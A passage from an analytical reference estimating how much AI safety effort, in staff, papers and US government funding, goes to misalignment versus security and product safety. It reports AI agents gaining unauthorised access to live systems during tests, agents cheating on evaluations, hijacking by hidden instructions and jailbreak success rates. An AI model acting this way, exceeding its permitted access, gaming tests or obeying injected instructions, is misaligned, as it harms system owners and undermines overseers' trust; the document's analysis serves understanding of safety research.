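The definition of safety included making AI tools fit human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from driving users into psychosis, so it combined alignment, cybersecurity and product safety. Glass.ai also counted people generously. It looked for safety workers among people with generic titles, and it included bug bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts. Those last two groups don't fit well in a count of full-time staff, and some of them may not be among the 11,000 employees.

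OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figures were too low, but again declined to provide their own. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed to safety across the company. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not respond.

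Anthropic's objection is plausible. According to the column, the search probably missed relevant staff at every company, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes many of its safety goals as needing people from many departments. But "reducing risks from advanced AI" covers much more than alignment research. The roadmap divides the work into security, safeguards against dangerous use, alignment and policy. Anthropic could be right that it has far more than 119 people in those four areas and still have fewer than 119 in alignment.

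The companies could have settled the matter by publishing a number. Their refusal makes their objection hard to accept in full, though it doesn't show that the true number is small, because a company may also want to hide from competitors how it divides its researchers. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*), but he gave no figure either, and he included informing the public in those efforts.

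### From 373 to a strict count

On Glass.ai's data, the strict count has to be lower than 373, because that figure includes everyone Glass.ai found who works on securing AI tools or protecting users' mental health, as well as every alignment researcher it found. The two numbers would be equal only if the search had found nobody working on security or mental health, which is hard to believe of companies with hundreds of millions of users and valuable model weights to protect.

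Glass.ai's published figures do not show how many safety staff work on alignment. If the share is between one quarter and three quarters, the same guess used earlier for computing power, that would be 93 to 280 people, or 0.8% to 2.5% of the workforce.

Another source, a public list of AI safety organisations from September 2025, points toward the low end of that range. It estimated 85 full-time technical safety staff, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Its compiler relied partly on the safety teams' publications and has acknowledged that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind may be too low. Six months later, Glass.ai found three times as many people at Anthropic. Hiring could explain some of the difference, but Glass.ai's wider definition probably explains more.

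The true number of people doing alignment work may still be higher than any of these figures, because some of the other 10,600 or so employees may do it under generic titles. If just 2% of them worked mainly on alignment, that would add more than 200 people and raise the strict low estimate from 93 to about 305. So 373 is an upper limit only on the number of alignment researchers Glass.ai found.

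The 3.4% also depends on which employees are counted. The total of 11,000 includes sales, legal and accounting staff, whom a company hires as its business grows. If, hypothetically, 3,000 of the 11,000 were researchers and engineers, the 373 safety staff would be 12% of technical employees. Neither percentage is directly comparable to safety's 6% share of Anthropic's research compute, which would be better compared with alignment researchers as a share of all researchers at Anthropic.

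Olson took the small numbers as a sign of weak commitment, and mentioned that one person was the primary author of the long document of moral guidelines that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour. Olson also noted that a core team of about a dozen did most of Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize. The protein-folding example weakens the argument, because it suggests that a small team can do important research if it has good people and enough compute. Headcounts are better evidence of the resources a company devotes to a purpose than of the results it gets.

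### Anthropic's transfers

In 2026 the developers began announcing staff transfers. These are more informative than general statements of commitment, because a company that moves an engineer loses that engineer's work on something else. The transfers still need to be sorted by purpose.

Anthropic's first large transfer of staff followed incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31, 2026. About 150 product engineers had temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work during an earlier company-wide push, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* described the move as still under way and "primarily"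 for security.

The accounts differ on timing, but both list security as a main purpose and neither lists alignment. None of the 150 engineers belongs in the strict count, even though the post has "alignment" in its title. Their security work counts as cybersecurity, and their reliability and privacy work is mostly product safety. Some of the work may belong in the wide count. In the same period, for example, Anthropic began blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, which would hinder both a thief copying the weights and a model trying to reach the internet.

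The transfers Anthropic announced on November 30 are harder to classify. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) paired them with a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next frontier model. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve both the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

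Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). It was now moving more than 100 others to the same work. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that this second group included some senior technical team leaders.

Neither announcement gives a split between alignment and security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, also lists safety, security and alignment together as the purposes. From the published information, the number of people who moved to alignment could be a handful or more than 100.

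At the same time, Anthropic described projects in both security and alignment. For security, it set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and began replacing outside software with its own. For alignment, it was improving its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data, and checking whether major changes to its algorithms would leave models easy to monitor before using those changes in training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also reports a product safety measure: the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse.

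The 18,000 fixes are the most striking number in the announcement, but they are weak evidence of how many people worked on security. Claude was helping to write the replacement software, and Amodei presented the number of flaws as typical of what AI was finding across the industry. A small team with good tools might have fixed most of them. Alignment work has no similar count, so anyone judging by the published numbers could easily overestimate security's share of the staff.

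There is a good argument for moving reinforcement learning staff to alignment, because the engineers who built the tasks on which models learned to cheat are well placed to fix them. If many of the transferred staff are doing that, they may contribute more to alignment than the same number of new hires. The argument is weaker for specialists in running models efficiently, whose skills would suit infrastructure and monitoring work at least as well.

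The moves also differ in how long they are meant to last. Rojas reported that the earlier dozens had moved to alignment and security work indefinitely, while the 150 product engineers had moved temporarily. The latest group may have moved because pretraining staff have less to do while a large run is delayed, and their old teams may want them back when it starts. But Anthropic said it would extend the delay if safety and security progress fell short, and it has not paused smaller internal research projects, which it expects to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

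Anthropic's transfers involved at least 270 people in total, if nobody moved twice. That is more than double the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai had found in March. More than half of the 270 were the product engineers, and the stated purposes of their transfer did not include alignment. For the rest, outsiders can confirm only that alignment was one of four reasons for moving them.

### OpenAI's transfer to security

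OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in September, as part of its response to the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the transfer counts as cybersecurity, but outsiders can't work out how many people moved without knowing the size of the group. In a Bloomberg podcast that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company needed to raise its standards for both security and alignment, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), which quoted him in Portuguese. In the passages quoted, he described slowing several runs and a very painful adjustment of many processes, but gave no staff numbers.

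OpenAI's August account of its security programme gives a better idea of what such engineers would do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) lists checking code changes, sorting security alerts, searching internal systems for attack routes, and basic work such as patching and access control. Most of this work would be necessary even if models were perfectly aligned. Network isolation and monitoring could also help contain a misaligned agent, so there is a case for including them in the wide count.

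As models take over more of the work, headcount becomes a poorer measure of the effort a company puts into each purpose. AI already sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before they reach a human analyst, and alignment research may also come to rely more on models. Anthropic plans to keep each new model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for 14 days after training, but will allow its use for security, alignment and safety once the model is cleared for internal use. During those two weeks, a safety researcher at the company could have a more capable assistant than a colleague working on the next model, a difference that wouldn't show up in headcount.

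### Researchers outside the companies

The September 2025 list also covers nonprofits, university groups, government bodies and small companies around the world. Its total is about 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety. Subtracting 90 for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta leaves about 530 outside those four companies.

The compiler found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on technical safety. The largest entry outside the big developers is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, followed by Apart Research, a nonprofit, with 40, and METR, with 31. Apart Research is listed again with 10, so the total probably contains at least one small double count.

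Some of the 530 work outside alignment. The list includes work on users' attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which is product safety, and about 20 people at groups classed as AI security. It also includes about 80 people at interpretability groups, only some of whom are looking for hidden objectives. The strict count is therefore below 530 on this data and below 373 on Glass.ai's, and the American part is smaller still.

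The list also undercounts, mainly at universities. It mostly includes groups that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it can miss a professor who studies the same problems but describes the work as ordinary machine learning. One academic who commented on the list thought these omissions outweighed the staff it wrongly included. The compiler agreed that the list really measures how many people work at AI safety organisations.

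The same compiler estimates that the technical field had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022, so it roughly doubled in three years. A curve fitted to the data grows by 21% a year. At that rate, the number outside the big developers would reach around 640 by September 2026. The list also includes nearly 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy, who don't do alignment research but whose work may influence what companies do about misalignment.

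## What published research is about

Published papers are a better guide to what researchers work on than job titles, because an abstract usually states the problem a paper addresses. Several groups have sorted thousands of papers by topic, mostly with the help of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They estimate that safety makes up about 2% to 12% of AI research. In the counts that separate out misalignment, only a small share of the safety papers directly address it.

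### Safety papers at the main conferences

AI researchers publish much of their most respected work at annual conferences. Three of the largest are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and NeurIPS, which accept roughly 20 to 30% of the papers they receive. A count released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that these conferences accepted from 2019 onward. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class was meant for work on misalignment and on the risks of the most capable models.

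The model classified 9 of 2,701 accepted papers (0.3%) as safety papers in 2019. The share was 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% (999 of 11,979 papers) in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS takes place at the end of the year, but the three conferences have had similar shares.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found almost the same growth at ten conferences, including some on language processing and on AI ethics. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because both relied on closely related language models and similar definitions, and about 59% of Silva and Oduro's 69,290 papers come from the same three conferences. Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and found that none of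 the 2,182 safety papers in their sample named those communities in the abstract.

Most of the recent growth comes from outside the specialised safety field. The 2026 count checked papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. It estimates that it missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the result much. Ordinary university and company budgets probably paid for most of the other 804 papers, so a tally of safety grants and safety teams would miss that money.

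### The conference papers sorted by purpose

The 2026 count also assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subfields. The table below groups these subfields using the questions about adversary, need and stated purpose from the start of this reference. The totals cover all years from 2019, though 43% of the papers are from 2026.

| Likely purpose | Subfields and number of papers | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
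| Misalignment, strict count | Scalable oversight 164, monitoring 53, scheming and deception 34, agent foundations 27, control 9, model organisms 5 | 292 | 12.5% |
| Added by the wide count | Interpretability 657, alignment training 457 | 1,114 | 47.9% |
| Product safety | Red-teaming 286, safeguards 199, biorisk 3 | 488 | 21.0% |
| Cybersecurity or product safety | Adversarial robustness 298 | 298 | 12.8% |
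| No single purpose | Dangerous-capability tests 55, multi-agent safety 45, policy 26, forecasting 8, AI welfare 2 | 136 | 5.8% |
| **Total** | | **2,328** | **100%** |

Scalable oversight is another name for the amplified oversight described earlier. Control means limiting the damage a model could do if it were misaligned. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail.

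Misalignment accounts for 12.5% of the safety papers on the strict count and 60.4% on the wide one. If the mix in 2026 was the same as over the whole period, about 125 papers that year had misalignment as their main target on the strict count, or 1% of all papers ICLR and ICML accepted. The wide count would give about 600 papers, or 5%.

The strict figure is probably too low, because some interpretability papers are about finding hidden objectives and some alignment training papers are about preventing cheating or deception. If a quarter of the papers in those two subfields belonged in the strict count, the count would roughly double to 571, or 24.5% of safety papers. The strict count may also include a few monitoring papers that are about screening users and don't belong in it.

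Grouping Silva and Oduro's subfields the same way puts 187 of their safety papers (8.6%) in the strict count and 1,346 (61.7%) in the wide count. In both datasets, the wide count is about 60% of safety papers and the strict count is about a tenth. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together make up a quarter of safety papers in both, but adversarial robustness alone is 12.8% in one and 5.8% in the other. It is the only subfield with a good case for counting as cybersecurity, so cybersecurity's share could more than double depending on which model sorted the papers.

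Neither breakdown ranks the three purposes fairly, because most research on product safety falls outside the "safety" class. This reference counts bias and privacy as product safety, but Silva and Oduro place them under ethics. They found 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination and 976 on privacy and surveillance. The total, 2,754, is nearly 15 times the strict count for misalignment in the same sample and twice the wide count. Cybersecurity is harder to rank because security researchers have their own conferences, which neither dataset includes.

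Silva and Oduro argue that the catastrophic risks used to justify safety research hardly appear in it. They point out that control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biorisk together account for only 28 papers, or 1.3%. The same four subfields make up 4.3% of the safety papers in the count that runs to 2026. But the argument depends on leaving out oversight, monitoring and theory, which address the same risks less directly. A good deal of control research also appears only in preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, which these datasets exclude.

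The mix of topics has also changed. According to Silva and Oduro, research on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while research on attacking, testing or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations fell from 18% to less than 1%. The early percentages are unreliable because there were only 34 safety papers in 2020. In the other count, adversarial robustness, not interpretability, was the largest subfield in the first few years.

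### What the companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) concludes that alignment research at AI companies comes closer to crowding out product safety than the reverse, even though product safety has paying customers and lawsuits behind it. The study covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. A keyword search, followed by classification with a language model, identified 1,178 of them (12.5%) as research on safety and reliability. Adjusted for how many of each paper's authors worked at these institutions, the share was 16% for the companies and 12% for the universities.

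The language model then put each safety paper into one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment before release
- risks after release, such as addictiveness and persuasion
- ethics and bias
- safety of agents and groups of agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Company research concentrated on alignment and testing, and both had grown quickly. Policy and the risks that arise after release had been low priorities for companies throughout, and Strauss and colleagues found that only academic researchers now studied bias. A separate keyword search for papers on medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and similar high-risk matters found 67 from companies and 217 from universities, or 4% and 6% of their respective papers on generative AI. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderating or filtering content.

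The "alignment" category is much broader than alignment research as defined here. It covers making AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless" as well as preventing deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. One paper in the dataset is an early version of OpenAI's work on training models to follow instructions, which is ordinary feedback training. Strauss and colleagues say that applied alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. Much of this category would therefore belong only in the wide count.

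So the finding is mainly that the companies publish more on how models behave in the laboratory than on what happens to users after release. The laboratory work includes feedback training and many tests of chatbots' medical answers, both of which also improve the product. Some misalignment research is counted as research on effects after release, because the keyword search grouped reward hacking with addictive and persuasive behaviour. The search found only 6 company papers and 16 university papers in that group.

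The study by Strauss and colleagues may also understate how much companies work on product safety, because it leaves out system cards. Developers issue these documents with a new model to report how they tested it, and they contain much of the product safety testing that companies make public. Companies also hold almost all the data on how people use their products, and Strauss and colleagues point out that companies could face lawsuits if they publish evidence of harm. Given that risk, we would expect few papers on harm to users even if companies studied it closely. The lack of papers still hurts outside researchers, who can't check work that isn't published.

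In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, used a narrower definition that covered only technical research meant to prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. It sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated January 2022 to July 2024, into nine approaches. These approaches included interpretability, better use of human feedback and "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The institute found no papers on control, and few or none on model organisms, the safety of interacting agents, or designing systems to be safe from the outset. It suggested that companies might be nervous about model organisms because a model that visibly misbehaves could encourage regulation.

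That result is now mostly of historical interest, because Anthropic has since published work on model organisms and OpenAI monitors its own agents on a large scale. An interpretability researcher who checked the dataset also said it missed about half of Google DeepMind's papers in his field. The institute had searched for keywords in titles and for papers linked from the companies' websites, and it acknowledged that neither search had found most of the missing papers he listed.

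The companies publish at conferences, often with outside researchers. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 conference count, 107 have an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107, so counting every paper with a company author would overstate the companies' share of the work.

### Anthropic's falling share

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) instead counts what each company chooses to put on its own website: 86 posts by Anthropic since 2021, 59 by OpenAI since 2016, and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind since 2023. A language model judged from the title alone whether each was probably about safety. A statistical curve of the results shows safety's share rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, and falling steadily at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic surprised the author, who concluded that the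 company's reputation for safety came mostly from its output around 2023.

The fall is weak evidence that Anthropic did less safety research. Anthropic publishes many of its alignment results on a separate blog, which the count left out. A reader listed about 15 missing posts, a large addition to a sample of 86, on subjects such as lie detection and models that only pretend to accept their training. The author agreed that a new version should include them. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also suggests that the company may have started to write more about its products.

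Comparing the three companies is even riskier. Companies promote a front-page post more deliberately than an entry in a list of papers. Google DeepMind also publishes many science papers unrelated to chatbots, which lower safety's share of its output even if safety's share of its language model work is the same as at the other two companies. The three companies' margins of error also overlap or nearly do.

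### How much of the research is American

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, publishes the best-known figures on AI safety research by country. From 2019 to 2024, 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety had at least one author at a US organisation, which was 21% of the world total. China came next with 12%. The US share of the most cited articles was higher, at 30%. US output grew by 66% over the period, compared with 365% for China.

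An earlier edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, gave the United States 30% of about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. That is about 13,500 articles, more than the 11,829 in the later edition. The later edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, a much busier year, so the American total should have gone up. ETO's method or its data on authors must have changed between the editions, so comparing them doesn't show a collapse in the American share.

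ETO also defines safety very broadly. It trained a model to find anything "in the ballpark" and warns that some of the results are false positives. One of the ten companies with the most safety articles is Robert Bosch, a German engineering firm known for car parts, with 93. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, although the tenth company has only 76 articles. This may be partly because academic databases often miss research that companies publish on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in the database they used and had to collect them from the company's site. ETO's figures are useful for comparing countries in safety and reliability research as a whole, but they can't show how much American research concerns misalignment.

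### Why the percentages differ

Two more counts show how widely the results can vary. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 conference papers for keywords and had a language model check the matches. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. *Brainrot* (2026) put safety at about 12% of generative AI papers at leading conferences in 2025.

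| Count | Period | Safety papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference count of 2026 | 2026 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Silva and Oduro | 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| *Brainrot* | 2025 | over 2,000 | about 12% |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020 to 2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| ETO | 2018 to 2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different years. Safety's share grew so fast that a six-year average is far below the latest figure. The estimates also start from different sets of papers. ETO compares safety with all AI research published in English, including a great deal of applied work, while Strauss and colleagues look only at generative AI research at eleven leading institutions.

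The definition of safety matters at least as much. *Brainrot* puts safety's share at about 9% for 2022, while the 2026 conference count puts it at 1.0% for the same year at three of the same conferences. The most common safety topic in *Brainrot* is "information hazards", which usually means leaks of private or dangerous information. The conference count covered misalignment and the dangers of highly capable models.

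Machine classification adds a smaller error. Keywords alone sort papers badly, since "alignment" can also mean lining up two images and "bias" can be a statistical term. Language models handle context better, but their results depend on the definition they are given. Silva and Oduro tested their model by having another company's model classify a sample of the same papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper was about safety or ethics at all, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper. Much of the agreement on the second question could have arisen by chance, because most of the papers met that criterion. One of the authors reviewed the disagreements and sided with the study's own labels in 73% of them. This suggests that the broad totals are sound, but borderline papers could easily have been classified differently.

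Most of the difference between the 12.5% found by Strauss and colleagues and Silva and Oduro's much lower figures comes from how each pair of results defines safety. Silva and Oduro's closest sample in time covers 2020 to 2024 and has 49,130 papers, of which they class 900, or 1.8%, as safety. Strauss and colleagues also count bias and privacy as safety. Silva and Oduro have 3,013 ethics papers for those years, most of them on such topics. Adding all the ethics papers raises the share to 8.0%, which closes 6.1 of the 10.7 percentage points between the two results.

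The remaining 4.5 points have at least two sources. Strauss and colleagues include research on reliability and on testing models' performance, much of which Silva and Oduro put in other classes. Strauss and colleagues also leave out papers that aren't about generative AI, such as work on the mathematics of learning, where safety seldom comes up. The published figures don't show how much each source contributes.

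Two studies can also reach similar percentages by coincidence, while counting different papers. Safety makes up 3.1% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's dataset for 2020 to 2025, close to Roytburg and Miller's 2.8%. But when Silva and Oduro matched the two datasets by title, they found that they had classified only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. They had classified another 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

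### What papers cannot show

Publication bias means that published research is not a representative sample of all research. In most sciences the main cause is that striking results are easier to publish than failures, but at AI companies competition matters more. A company helps its competitors when it explains how to make a model more capable, but it usually loses little by explaining how to detect when a model is lying, and may improve its reputation.

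Selective publication can greatly increase safety's share of a company's papers. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities, and it publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the others. Safety would then account for 5 of its 14 papers, or 36%, but only 10% of its research. If the company published an even smaller fraction of its capabilities projects, safety's share of its papers would rise without any new safety work.

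There are signs of growing secrecy. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and they mention a press report that the company was deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. Part of the drop may instead reflect DeepMind's move from pure research to building products.

Safety work goes unpublished too. Cybersecurity is probably the least visible of the three purposes, because describing exactly how a company protects its model weights would help thieves. Alignment researchers can't always publish their work either. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports second-hand that safety researchers at Google DeepMind have said it is becoming harder to get resources or permission to publish. Routine safeguards may never become papers because they contain nothing new. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents takes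 a lot of computing power, but monitoring accounts for only 53 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count.

The cost of a paper varies just as widely. A mathematician can write one on agent foundations with almost no computing power, while an experiment on a frontier model may need thousands of expensive chips. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* mentions that fellows at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, each get $12,000 of compute. The earlier estimate of $360 million for Anthropic's safety compute in half a year would cover 30,000 such allowances. MATS nonetheless led 48 of the safety papers in the conference count, more than any other organisation its compilers tracked, including companies that spend far more.

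The number of papers doesn't measure progress either. The former trader who wrote the same post had an AI model collect and summarise nearly 4,000 safety papers, starting from about 350 and following citations. He thought most were not substantive and that academics had written them mainly to advance their careers. He had been studying the field for about a month, so his opinion is weak evidence of the papers' quality. But academics do have a career incentive to publish, and interpretability gives researchers an almost endless supply of interesting puzzles, whether or not the answers make AI safer.

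Papers also appear long after they are funded. Researchers submitted most of the papers in the 2026 conference count before the Hugging Face incident in July, so the 8.3% does not reflect the staff and computing power that companies have moved to safety since then.

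## What US government agencies fund

Federal budget documents rarely separate work on misalignment from other AI research, so spending on it is hard to trace even though Congress votes on the money and agencies publish most of their programs. The firmest figure is the $10 million a year that a small testing center in the Commerce Department gets for all its work. Other agencies have mostly funded robustness (a system's ability to keep working under unusual or hostile conditions) and assurance (producing evidence that a system will behave as specified).

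### The Commerce Department's testing center

The center, part of NIST, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. The latest change followed an executive order requiring agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

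CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still gave the figure as $10 million a year on November 8, after the fiscal year had ended in September. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a vendor's blog post, reported that the $10 million was part of $55 million that NIST had for AI in fiscal 2026, out of a total NIST budget of $1.85 billion.

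The center's annual budget would pay for five days of Anthropic's safety compute, based on the earlier estimate of $360 million for the first half of 2026, or about $2 million a day.

A budget of this size also limits how many people the center can employ. If a technical employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for about 33 people, with nothing left for compute. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the center needed more resources, partly because the experts it wants can earn much more at companies.

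The British government's AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute has almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press put the institute's funding at about eight times the center's. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, which funds outside alignment researchers.

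The American center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

The center's official task list has little to do with misalignment. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells staff to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" when they test models for dangers to national security. It also tells them to compare American models with adversaries' models, look for security flaws and foreign influence in the latter, and oppose foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. A slide that NIST (2026) presented in March lists five focus areas for the center: two on the adoption of American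 AI at home and abroad, one on competition with China, one on secure deployment, and one on protection from adversaries.

The task list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" in the context of foreign models, and its example is a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets someone in or makes a model misbehave when it receives a signal. If a developer planted the backdoor, the model is doing what its developer intended, so looking for it is cybersecurity rather than work on misalignment.

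The words "such as" allow the center to study other risks, and it has people who could do so. Transformer reported that the center's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI.

### What the center tests for

Four of the center's model evaluations from 2025 and 2026 show what it does in practice. All four cover Chinese models, and none has misalignment as its main subject.

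NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption. The security tests included agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

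The hijacking tests fall under cybersecurity, and the jailbreak tests fall under product safety. The evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Users may not want this, but it isn't misalignment if the developer trained the models to do it.

The center evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. In July it published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model whose weights anyone can download. The center judged the model about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It also found that the model's safeguards would let it help write attack code and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models.

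NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the British institute, followed six days later and dealt only with hacking. In one test, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own "when directed to do so".

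That condition separates a capability test from a misalignment test. The evaluators told the model to attack and measured how far it got. In a misalignment test, they would give it a different task and see whether it attacked anyway, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face. A capability test still helps against misalignment, because a model that can't hack does less damage if its objectives are wrong. That is an argument for including these cyber tests in the wide count.

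The center's research posts come a little closer. In two posts about security, NIST described new hijacking attacks that the center developed with the British institute and drew lessons from a competition in which people tried to break AI agents. In a third post, published in December 2025, NIST explained how agents can use their tools to cheat on tests. Staff built a program that searched records of the center's earlier tests for cheating. Such cheating is reward hacking or something very like it, but the post belongs in the wide count because its stated aim was to make test results more accurate.

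The table sorts these seven publications and one piece of guidance from October 2026, described below.

| Publication | Subject | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek evaluation | Performance, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship | Foreign competition, cybersecurity and product safety |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation | Capabilities of a Chinese model | Foreign competition |
| GLM-5.2 evaluation | Capabilities, hacking, safeguards | Foreign competition, cybersecurity and product safety |
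| Kimi K3 evaluation | Hacking | Cybersecurity |
| Post on agent hijacking | Attacks by outsiders | Cybersecurity |
| Post on a red-teaming competition | Attacks by outsiders | Cybersecurity |
| Post on cheating in tests | Agents that game their tasks | Misalignment, wide count |
| Guidance on incidents | Agents that act without instructions | Misalignment, strict count |

One of the eight (12.5%) belongs in the strict count and two (25%) in the wide count. If the center divided its money in the same proportions, it would spend $1.25 million to $2.5 million a year on misalignment. This estimate is very rough, because an evaluation of a large model costs more than a blog post and the list leaves out technical documents on subjects such as the statistics of testing. The upper limit is firmer, at $10 million a year if the center did nothing else.

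The center's unpublished work may have a different mix. It tests American models before release under agreements with their developers. In June 2026 the administration told it to stop publishing assessments while officials carried out a new executive order, but Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that internal testing continued. The ban cannot have been complete, because the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 evaluations came out in July. But by November the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

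AI companies' safety documents give some indirect evidence about the unpublished tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American center found. The center may have found fewer, or it may have reported its findings only inside the government.

NIST has also held back product safety research. In October 2024 it led an exercise in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, such as by giving false information or leaking private data. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reported that the finished study remained unpublished after the change of administration. Counting only what the government publishes therefore understates its work on more than one of the three purposes.

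### Guidance on agents that act without instructions

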